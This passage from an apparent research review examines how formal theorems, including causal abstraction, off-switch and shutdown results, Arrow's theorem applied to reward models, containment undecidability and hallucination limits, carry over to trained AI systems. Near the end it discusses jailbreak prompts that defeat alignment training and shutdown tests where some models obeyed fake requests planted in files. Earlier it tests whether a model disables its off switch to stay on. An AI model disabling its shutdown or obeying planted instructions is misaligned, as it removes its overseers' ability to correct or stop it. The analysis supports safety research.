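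For one algorithm, which copies the first object into its intermediate variable, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it.

### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store concepts along directions in the space of their internal states. If so, a rotation is enough to find the concepts, and anything that requires a more complicated map is suspect. The experiments give this some support. As the largest Pythia model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say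 they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the restriction part of the definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, so a system implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of translations. They knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols nonlinearly, so a search limited to rotations would miss those symbols.

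The choice of class is therefore a modelling assumption about how networks store information. The accuracy score can't justify this choice, because researchers must choose the class before computing the score. They overlook real variables if the class is too narrow and find variables that aren't there if it is too broad.

Even rotations can be too broad a class of maps. Suppose a network has two neurons, x + y + z and x + y − z, and outputs the first without using the second. Half the sum of the neurons is x + y, and half their difference is z. These values are 3 and 3 for the base input (1, 2, 3), and 9 and 6 for the source input (4, 5, 6). Replacing the base's half-sum with the source's gives 9 and 3, so the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12, just as a model that first computes x + y and then adds z would. The two match for every pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100%, although the map only rotates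 the axes by 45°, apart from scale. Yet the network's output comes entirely from a neuron that adds all three numbers at once, and deleting the other neuron would not change it.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in real language models. A parasite feature links two unrelated directions in a network's state, one that separates the inputs in some way and another that changes the output. The paper proves that whenever two such directions exist and the inputs are separated well enough, some reversible linear map makes the two directions look like a single working variable. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

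In one experiment, researchers searched Pythia-1B for a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a "variable" that strongly affected the verb.

That is harmless, since nobody would believe the result. Their other example is more worrying because it looks like a discovery. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column, and a published benchmark had suggested that language models might do the same. Rotations hadn't found a variable for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map did. Swapping it changed the answer from 91 to 81, as it should. But deleting the two dimensions the map used only lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting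 two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

A deletion test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also discuss a reply to an earlier criticism of the same kind. The reply is that a real variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't by itself show that a variable is spurious. Still, the test is easy to run, and a claim to have found a variable is much weaker without it.

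### Requiring the map to generalize

Another reply is that a map full of memorized answers should fail on new inputs, and it often does. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the new names was low. Wu and colleagues' untrained model failed its checks in the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard think questions about implementation are best studied together with generalization and prediction.

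Testing the map on new inputs is probably the best general defence against memorization, but it doesn't catch parasite features. For example, the map for the network with the unused neuron works for every number, including numbers far outside the range used to find it. Researchers also have to decide which new inputs the map should handle. In the Pythia experiments, flexible maps did generalize to test sentences with familiar names, but as with generalization bounds, success on one distribution doesn't guarantee success on another.

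Sutter and colleagues report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that many algorithms can match the same network. So even a map that generalizes is only evidence that this algorithm is a good description of the network, not that it is the only one.

### Identifying agents from the outside

The safety theorems require an agent, which is more specific than addition or a price check. Researchers often decide which part of a system is the agent without much justification. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition, roughly that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. It also gives an algorithm for finding agents from experimental data.

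A model that disables its off switch might do so to stay on, or it might disable switches out of habit. To test this, researchers could rewire the switch so that it only turns off a lamp, and make the change visible to the model. If the model was disabling the switch to stay on, it should now leave it alone, but if it acts out of habit, it will still disable the switch. Unlike an interchange intervention, this test changes the model's environment and leaves the network unchanged.

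A network might adapt as soon as it learns about the rewiring, or only after developers retrain it. Adaptation through retraining shows that the training process can be redirected, which is close to what Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. Only immediate adaptation is evidence that the trained network itself chooses actions for their consequences.

MacDermott and colleagues measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a particular goal (*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, 2024). They start from a known utility function. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then check how well the best of these policies predicts what the system does.

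For example, suppose a system repeatedly chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also picks the better option 90% of the time, and predicts each choice 0.531 bits better on average than a coin toss would. This advantage is 1 bit for a system that always picks the better option and 0 for one that picks at random. It is also 1 bit for a system that always picks the worse option, because the policies being compared include those with the lowest utility. The measure therefore detects whether the utility function explains the behaviour, whether the system favours high utility or low.

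*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other, by taking the ratio of their probabilities of producing a given policy. For example, the more goal-directed way might draw a reward function at random and find its best policy, while the other draws a policy at random.

Both approaches depend on which goals the researcher considers, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. Causal abstraction depends on the choice of maps in much the same way.

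### Agents that can do many things must contain a world model

A planner needs a world model, meaning some way to predict what each action would lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have one. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can consist of up to n steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can work out the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

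√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two outcomes. Suppose pressing a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent has to press the lever 20 times, and must bet at the start on whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times. It succeeds if its bet is correct. If it bets on "more than 5" when k is 5 and on "at most 6" when k is 6, it is treating the probability that a press opens the door as about 6/20, or 30%. Repeating this for every action and state produces a complete model of the environment.

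If P is 50%, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the error is at most about 10 percentage points. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one still needs an accurate model if its goals are long enough. With n = 5,001, its error is at most about 3 points. But for an event with a probability of 0.1%, the error limit with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.67%, more than six times the probability, so a capable agent may know very little about rare disasters.

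Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents whose goals depend only on the next step. Such an agent's optimal behaviour gives no useful information about the probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Even so, the average error in the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the longest goal the agent could handle well on average. This is encouraging, because real agents also fail completely at some tasks.

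The method needs only the agent's choices and no map from its internal states, so it avoids Sutter and colleagues' objection. But the proof requires an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses these restrictions.

The proof also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. That rules out permanent shutdown, since no other state can be reached from the off state. So the environments in the off-switch theorem and in most of the power-seeking results don't meet this condition. A researcher could apply the theorem to the part of the environment where the agent stays on, but that would leave out what the switch does.

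Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that looked up its actions in an enormous table, with a good action listed for every goal and every history, would satisfy the theorem without planning. But they cite earlier work suggesting that some agents trained without an explicit world model learn to plan.

### Finding a goal and a planner

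Some of the theorems apply whether or not the network contains a planner. The off-switch theorem is about behaviour, so it applies to any policy that maximizes expected reward, even one stored in a table. Most of Thornley's preference conditions are about choices too. Looking inside the network is still useful because nobody can observe its choices in every situation that matters. If researchers knew that its choices came from a goal and a planner, they could predict what it would do in situations they hadn't observed.

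To show this by causal abstraction, they would need an algorithm with at least three variables: the goal, the predicted result of each available action, and the choice, which is the action whose predicted result best meets the goal. They could then run several tests on a model that works in a simulated office and has an off switch:

1. Swap the goal between two runs with different instructions. The model should pick the best action for the new goal in its present situation, including in situations that weren't used to find the map.
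2. Swap only the predictions, taking them from a run in which the switch is disconnected. A model that disables the switch in order to stay on should stop doing so.
3. Delete the directions that supposedly hold the predictions. The model should get much worse at choosing actions by their results, and deleting random directions should do much less damage.
4. Repeat the search on an untrained network, with the same class of maps, chosen in advance. It should fail.

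This is much harder than finding two yes-or-no variables in a question about prices. The tests also work only for goals that vary from one input to another. An instruction in the prompt varies, but the goals that worry people most are ones that training might instil permanently, such as the learned reward functions that Krakovna and Kramar assume. If a goal is the same in every run, there is no source run with a different value to copy from. Researchers could try to copy a different value from another network trained with a different reward, but two separately trained networks will generally store the same concept in different directions. Copies of one model, each fine-tuned briefly toward a different goal, might stay similar enough for the swap to work. Researchers could try this now with small models, using harmless goals they chose themselves so that they know what the search should find.

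## Irrelevance and impossibility theorems in economics

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a particular network fits a theorem's assumptions. Economists often don't test whether a real market fits, because they already know that none does. They use some of their best-known theorems to find out which of the false assumptions matter.

### A theorem about debt

A company can raise money by selling shares or by borrowing. Lenders receive fixed interest, and shareholders own whatever profit is left. Modigliani and Miller (1958), in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, proved that under certain conditions the mix makes no difference to the total value of a company's shares and debt. The main conditions are:

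- **Comparable firms:** there are other companies whose profits before interest always rise and fall in the same proportion.
- **Perfect markets:** trading is free, no single trader can move prices, and identical streams of income sell at the same price.
- **Equal borrowing:** investors can borrow at the same interest rate as companies.
- **Safe debt:** everyone is certain that borrowers will pay.
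- **No profit tax.**

The proof also takes it for granted that borrowing doesn't change the profit itself.

Suppose two companies always earn the same profit as each other, averaging 100 a year. One has no debt, and investors value it at 1,000. The other owes 400 at 5%, so it pays 20 a year in interest. The theorem implies that the indebted company's shares are worth 600, so its shares and debt together are also worth 1,000.

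If those shares sold for 700 instead, an investor who owned 10% of them could sell for 70, borrow 40 at 5%, and buy 11% of the debt-free company for 110. The investor's yearly income would change from 0.10(X − 20) = 0.10X − 2 to 0.11X − 2, so the investor would pay the same interest but get a larger share of the profit. Every shareholder in the indebted company has the same reason to sell, which pushes the share price down.

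If the indebted company's shares sold for 500, its shares and debt would total 900, and investors would gain by switching the other way. Someone with 10% of the debt-free company could sell that stake for 100 and buy a ninth of the indebted company's shares and a ninth of its debt. That investor would receive a ninth of the interest and a ninth of the profit left after interest, which add up to X/9 instead of X/10. Either switch makes the investor more money in any year with a profit, so the argument doesn't depend on how investors feel about risk.

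Borrowing at 5% when shareholders expect 10% does not lower the firm's overall cost of capital, because debt makes the remaining shares riskier. Their expected return rises to 80/600, or 13.3%, which exactly cancels the advantage of the lower rate. *How does M&M hold up today?* (Gifford, 1998) quotes a joke Miller liked to use to explain the theorem, in which the baseball player Yogi Berra asks for his pizza in eight slices instead of four because he is hungry.

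### What a profit tax changes

With a 25% tax on profits after interest, the debt-free company pays 25 a year on average, and the indebted one pays 25% of 80, which is 20. If the debt is permanent, the indebted company saves 5 every year. That saving is as certain as the interest, so investors value it at 5/0.05 = 100. The 400 of debt therefore adds 100 to the company's value, which is the tax rate times the debt.

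Modigliani and Miller got this wrong at first. In 1958 they wrote that the same type of proof would show that a company's value is proportional to its income after tax. In the example, average income after tax is 75 without debt and 80 with it. If the debt-free company is now worth 750, the indebted one would be worth 800, so the debt would add only 50. But the proof requires one income stream to be a scaled-up copy of the other, and here the extra 5 is certain while the rest of the income isn't. They published a correction in 1963. A proof checker would probably have exposed the mistake, because it wouldn't have accepted their assurance that the same type of proof would work.

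The corrected formula implies that companies should borrow as much as they can. Most don't, so the tax can't be the only condition that matters. For example, heavy debt can bankrupt a company that would otherwise survive, and investors may pay more personal tax on interest than on gains from shares.

Thirty years after the original theorem, Miller wrote that showing what doesn't matter can also show, by implication, what does. He rejected some readers' conclusion that financing never matters. If borrowing does change a company's value, at least one of the theorem's conditions must be false, so economists can check each condition to find out why. Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* also treats the irrelevance theorems as a starting point for finding what is relevant.

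### Bargaining over smoke

Economists read the Coase theorem in a similar way. Suppose a factory's smoke does 100 of damage a year to the laundry next door, and a filter would cost 60 a year. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory installs the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry pays it between 60 and 100 to install one. The filter is installed in both cases, and the law affects only who pays for it.

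That conclusion assumes that making a deal costs nothing. If negotiating and enforcing it costs the laundry 50 a year, stopping the smoke costs at least 110, which is more than the damage. So when the factory has the right to pollute, the smoke continues.

Coase (1991), in *The Institutional Structure of Production*, recalls that George Stigler, who named the Coase theorem, thought nobody could question its logic, only its domain. Coase agreed, but valued it mainly as a "stepping stone" to studying economies where transactions are costly because people have to discover prices, negotiate, write contracts, inspect goods and settle disputes. He had already used these costs to explain why companies exist, since a manager can direct employees without bargaining over every task. The theorem doesn't show that governments should leave pollution to private bargaining. In Coase's view, that depends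 on what real governments do, which can't be deduced from a theorem about costless deals.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem, published in the early 1950s, is an impossibility result about voting. A voting rule takes each voter's ranking of the options and produces one collective ranking. With at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
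- **Transitivity:** the collective ranking compares all the options and doesn't go in circles.
- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- **Independence:** whether A ranks above B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails on transitivity. Suppose three voters have these rankings:

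| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

Cycles like this can't occur if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line, such as low, medium and high taxes, and each voter has a favourite and likes options less the farther they are from it on either side. For example, if one voter ranks them low, medium, high, another medium, high, low, and a third high, medium, low, then majorities prefer medium to both of the others and high to low. If an odd number of voters are ordered by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats any other option, because the middle voter and everyone on the side away from that other option prefer it.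 The rankings in the table aren't single-peaked in any order, because each of A, B and C is some voter's last choice, and a single-peaked voter never ranks the middle one of three options last.

Much later research on voting can be sorted by the condition it gives up:

| What is given up | What becomes possible | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting on single-peaked preferences | Cycles can return when voters care about two issues at once |
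| Independence | The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking | Votes about C can change whether A beats B |
| Full transitivity, keeping it only for strict preferences | Rules that give several voters a veto | Some group whose members each have a veto always exists |
| Using rankings alone | Adding up how much each person gains | Someone has to compare one person's gains with another's |

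Giving up unanimity hardly helps, because the rules that remain either ignore the voters on some pairs of options, or follow one voter's ranking or its reverse. Thornley likewise uses his shutdown theorems to look for a condition to drop, and he chooses completeness.

The Borda count violates independence because whether A beats B can depend on where voters rank C. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. If the two voters then move C to last place, A wins with 8 points, although no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

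### Human feedback as a vote

Developers who train a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses usually first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that someone prefers response y to response z is 1/(1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as an economics problem, since developers have to collect people's preferences and combine them. When people disagree, fitting a single set of scores combines their preferences into one ranking, as a vote does.

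*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this voting rule is the Borda count, provided the model can give every response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate against a random alternative equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by actual win rate, as the Borda count does. A reward model fitted to the preferences of the five voters above would therefore score B highest, even though most of them prefer A.

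The scores also depend on which other responses people compared. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and adding paraphrases to the data can change the scores of unrelated answers. Giving less weight to responses that resemble many others fixes this, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

Unanimity holds when every response can have its own score, but real reward models calculate scores from features of the text. In a simple example from Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), a model scores responses by giving weights to two features, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The only voter values the first feature at 0.5 and the second at 1. With numbers filled in, the best-fitting weights are about 1 and 0.004:

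| Response | Features | Value to the voter | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The voter prefers C to B, but the model scores B higher. The two comparisons with A involve large differences in the first feature, so that feature gets nearly all the weight, and ranking C below B barely worsens the model's fit. Disagreement among several voters can limit the weights in much the same way, even if nothing explicitly restricts them.

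A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that there are datasets on which unanimity fails for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width of at least 2 with suitable limits on their weights. They don't show that it fails on the data developers use. For linear models, unanimity holds if the comparisons point equally in all directions and have equal length, and some other assumptions are met. Developers have at least some control over this condition because they can influence which comparisons they collect.

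Condorcet cycles are a different obstacle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that with at least three people, the probability of a cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

The second theorem depends on how people's rankings arise. Liu and colleagues draw them at random from a model that allows every ranking, and in the simplest case all rankings are equally likely. Ten responses can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and only 512 of those are single-peaked along a given line, so a random ranking is almost never single-peaked. If people's real disagreements lie mostly along one line, such as how cautious an answer should be, cycles could be much rarer than the theorem suggests.

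Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It looks for a random way of choosing responses that no alternative beats on average. For the three-voter cycle, it chooses A, B and C a third of the time each. If one response beats all the others, it always chooses that one. Halpern and colleagues report that, given one comparison per person, this method loses about as little welfare in the worst case as any method can. They also describe ways to collect more information. For example, asking each person for two comparisons is enough, under some conditions, to learn how strongly different groups feel. Collecting this information corresponds to dropping Arrow's restriction to rankings alone.

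### When is a false assumption acceptable?

In *Economic Models*, Gibbard and Varian (1978) distinguish approximations from caricatures. Someone who uses a model as an approximation believes its assumptions are nearly true and so expects its conclusions to be nearly true. A caricature exaggerates one feature of an economy to show what that feature does. Its assumptions needn't be nearly true, but its main conclusion should still hold when someone models the other features differently.

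Modigliani and Miller relaxed some of their theorem's assumptions themselves. The theorem still holds if interest rates rise with debt, provided they rise in the same way for every borrower. It also largely holds if investors find it hard to borrow, because those who already own company bonds can sell some instead. A profit tax does change the conclusion, so the theorem depends on the absence of such a tax but not on a constant interest rate.

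Robert Sugden asks what justifies drawing conclusions about the world from a model. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of a city as a checkerboard with two groups of people, who move only if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even when everyone would be happy in a mixed neighbourhood, the board usually ends up segregated. As Hoyningen-Huene (2018) explains in *Sugden on Economic Models*, Sugden thinks only inductive inference can connect such a model to reality, much as someone might generalize from several cities to another. The inference is stronger if the model describes a credible world. The University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling* quotes his requirement that the assumptions "must also cohere with what is known about causal processes in the real world".

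Judging models by their credibility rules out some bad ones, but what people find credible depends partly on what they are used to. Coase complained that economists had spent years studying a system that existed only in their minds, and presumably many of them found that system credible.

Dani Rodrik's *Economics Rules* (2015) treats economics as a collection of models and asks how to choose one for a given case. For example, economists disagree about whether a minimum wage reduces employment. If many employers compete for workers, a higher wage makes some workers too expensive to employ. But suppose the only employer in town has 10 workers at $10 an hour and would have to pay everyone $11 to attract another. The new worker would cost $11 plus $10 in raises, or $21 an hour, so the employer won't hire someone who adds $18 an hour in revenue. With a minimum wage of $11, the employer has to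 give the raises anyway, so the new worker adds only $11 to the wage bill and gets hired. To choose between such models, Rodrik recommends checking the assumptions the answer depends on, in this case how much choice of employer workers have, and whether each model's mechanism and other predictions match the facts.

The objection to reading theorems as maps is that a list of assumptions doesn't show which one fails in a given case, or by how much. In the debt example, the tax saving is worth 100. If the debt also creates a 20% chance of a bankruptcy that would cost 500, the expected loss is also 100, so financing looks irrelevant even though two assumptions are false. The list may also include an assumption that another proof doesn't need, or omit one that nobody noticed.

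Arrow's theorem gives somewhat firmer guidance, since every voting rule must violate at least one of its conditions. But the theorem doesn't show how often a violation would occur or how much harm it would do.

### Changing one condition at a time

Economists therefore need measurements as well as theorems. Companies with more debt also differ from those with less in other ways that affect their value, so simply comparing them isn't enough. One statistical study that tried to correct for these differences estimated the value of the tax saving at about 40% of a company's debt, after subtracting the extra personal tax on interest.

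Tax changes provide a cleaner test because they alter one condition while leaving most others unchanged. In *As Certain as Debt and Taxes* (2015), Heider and Ljungqvist used changes in US states' profit taxes, which happened at different times in different states. For each percentage point a state added to its tax, companies there raised their debt by about 0.4% of their assets. When states cut their taxes, companies did not reduce their debt. The increase in debt supports the tax explanation, but the theorem's list of conditions gives no reason to expect that companies would respond to tax increases and not to cuts.

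Even this isn't a perfect experiment, since states may raise taxes when their economies are doing badly. Transaction costs are harder to isolate, because a legal reform usually changes several of them at once.

Researchers who study human feedback can run better experiments than this. They can train the same reward model twice, changing only which comparisons it sees, and count how often it reverses a preference that everyone shares. To measure cycles, they need several people to compare the same three or more responses, but ordinary feedback data covers only a sparse set of comparisons. Until someone collects such data for the questions people disagree on most, it will be hard to tell whether cycles are a serious problem for reward models or a rare one.

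## Whether impossibility and possibility results carry over to trained systems

Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to reward models because it covers every rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one. The proof that a robot will leave its off switch alone covers only robots that meet a list of conditions, which a trained network may not meet. Some impossibility results therefore carry over to real systems more readily than possibility results do, but several of the best-known impossibility results about AI carry over badly.

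### The same logic, used differently

Impossibility and possibility theorems both depend on all their assumptions. If a theorem has five independent assumptions, and each is 90% likely to hold for a given system, the chance that they all hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases, the conclusion may still be true, but the theorem gives no reason to believe it.

Impossibility and possibility results can have the same logical form. Thornley's First Theorem is that any agent meeting six conditions interferes with its shutdown button, and the off-switch theorem is that any robot meeting certain other conditions defers to humans. The first is bad news and the second is good news only because of what people want from the agent.

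In practice, though, impossibility results often assume less than possibility results. A researcher trying to prove a guarantee needs only one safe design, and can add whatever conditions the proof requires. Nayebi's corrigibility theorem, for example, assumes five particular utility functions with carefully chosen weights. Proving that no design works means covering even designs nobody has thought of yet.

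Limits on what an idealized agent can do also apply to weaker agents. If a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power can't solve a problem, a language model with the same information can't either. Results about what an idealized agent would choose don't carry over in this way. The power-seeking theorems concern the choices of optimal agents, and an agent that plans badly may choose something else. Guarantees don't reliably carry over either. Neth argues that a robot with realistic doubts about its own reasoning may have no reason to defer to humans.

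A false assumption also affects the two kinds of result differently. If an impossibility result depends on one, what it rules out may still be possible. Thornley drops completeness to look for a shutdownable agent, and the Löbian obstacle disappears for agents that act on expected value instead of proofs. A possibility result with a false assumption no longer guarantees anything, and people may not notice. A generalization bound for the CoinRun agent would have stayed the same after researchers moved the coin, even though it no longer applied. A developer who relies on a guarantee therefore has to keep checking every assumption, while someone trying to get around an impossibility result needs only one to fail. Still, people who wrongly apply an impossibility result may give up on something feasible or excuse a fault they could have fixed.

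### Learning without assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorem is that all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs they haven't seen, averaged over every possible way to label the inputs. Suppose there are eight inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and an algorithm has seen six of them. The other two can have the labels 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so its average accuracy is 50%.

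The theorem's average gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings have no pattern. If real labels were like that, machine learning would be pointless. Zhang and colleagues' network, for example, did no better than guessing on new pictures after training on random labels. But real labels depend on what is in the picture, so the theorem, though correct, doesn't limit what a network can learn from them. Thorstad makes much the same objection to counting permuted reward functions.

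### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same argument as Nayebi's proof that no program can check every agent for corrigibility. Suppose a program called Harm could determine whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I, so Harm could determine whether any program stops on any input. No program can do that, so Harm can't exist. To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program on any input.

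*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containment, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs", so it may still be possible to tell whether a particular program is harmful. The definition of containment is also demanding, because the control program has to stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A control program that blocks everything it can't show to be safe would fail this definition without letting any harm through. It might block a lot of useful work, but most people wouldn't call that a failure of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the practical result is, at best, an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, which is a much weaker claim than their paper's title.

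An earlier version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) used busy beavers, which are tiny programs that do as much as possible before stopping, to illustrate how hard it is to tell whether a program will stop. At the time, people believed that about 40 programs with five internal states would run forever, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the question with a proof in the proof checker Coq that determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state programs stops. The longest-running program that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

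A problem can be undecidable in general even when people can answer every case they care about. But the five-state busy beaver value was the first new one in over 40 years, and five-state programs are far simpler than any AI system. For six-state programs, the longest known run that eventually halts was already more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps in 2016.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can judge every AI, and propose building AIs from parts with proven properties. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations, and developers already limit how much text a language model can produce, so these systems always stop. Checking every input is therefore possible in principle, but impractical because 1,000 bits of input allow about 10³⁰¹ possibilities. Melo and colleagues instead suggest checking each output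 as the system runs and replacing any bad one with a safe default. This guarantees that every output passes the check, but someone still has to write a check that captures what people want, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main difficulty.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that a system which rewrites itself won't remain the system that somebody checked. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a single finite system is decidable, though perhaps not in any reasonable time, but proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether the next change will preserve safety. This doesn't rule out proving that particular changes are safe, so a developer can refuse any change that comes without such a proof. Gumbau Mezquita says such restrictions sacrifice generality, which is fair, since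 they would rule out some good changes. But the theorem doesn't show how much usefulness the developer would lose.

### Hallucinations on infinitely many questions

A language model hallucinates when it produces something false as if it were true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define this as giving any answer other than the single correct one, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination too. Their proof lists all the models in some class and all the questions, and then constructs a "truth" that contradicts each model somewhere:

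| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

The correct answer to the first question differs from model A's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from model B's, and the correct answer to the third differs from model C's. If each question has enough possible answers, the correct one can differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, so every model is wrong infinitely often.

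A program can compute this truth, so some program outside the list gets every answer right. The theorem is that for each way of training a model, there is a truth the model never fully learns, not that some computable truth is beyond every program. Xu and colleagues infer that real models must hallucinate because their formal world is part of the real one. But the proof doesn't show that a model will fail on a question anybody would ask. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional", which doesn't follow from a theorem that doesn't establish how often models hallucinate.

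Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the theorem by constructing a set of correct answers for which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many questions. They also show why this matters less than it seems to: with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be as small as you like, whatever the correct answers are. Both results can hold because the questions a model gets wrong may rarely come up. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but users will see a failure only about once in a million questions.

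This possibility result is no more practical than the impossibility result. The proof uses an algorithm that memorizes its training data and returns a blank for anything else, so that data must include nearly every likely question. With 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of length 20. A version of the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no algorithm can do much better under such weak assumptions. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that researchers should make stronger assumptions that reflect how real language works.

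How tests are scored is a more useful explanation for the errors people see. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that hallucinations persist even in leading models, and argue that this is because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model that is 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. If the test instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing loses 0.6 points on average. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that if errors are inevitable, developers can only manage and disclose them, but if scoring encourages them, developers can change the scoring.

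### Prompts that defeat alignment training

A theorem about prompting carries over somewhat better to trained systems. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper, proves within its own framework that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it is therefore not secure against someone who can choose the prompt.

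In a simplified model of how this could work, a network writes either like a helpful author or like a malicious one, and the odds start at a million to one in favour of the helpful author. If each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come before malicious text as before helpful text, each sentence halves those odds. They are about even after 20 sentences, and about 1,000 to one in favour of the malicious author after 30.

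The paper cites jailbreaks of ChatGPT as evidence, and models from 2026 can still be steered by text they shouldn't trust. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, some models obeyed many of the fake requests planted in files, while others obeyed few or none. The theorem doesn't predict these differences. It shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and the prompt might be very long or hard to find. A developer can also limit the length of prompts or check outputs with a separate program.

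Still, the theorem shows a weakness in Suzuki and colleagues' reassurance. An error on one input in a million is negligible if inputs arrive at random, but not if an attacker is searching for that input.

### Nayebi's barriers to agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a communication problem. N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about each of M tasks until their estimates of how good the situation is differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The agents can start with different beliefs, but they are rational and want to agree. Nayebi argues that whatever is inefficient for such agents will be even less efficient for real ones.

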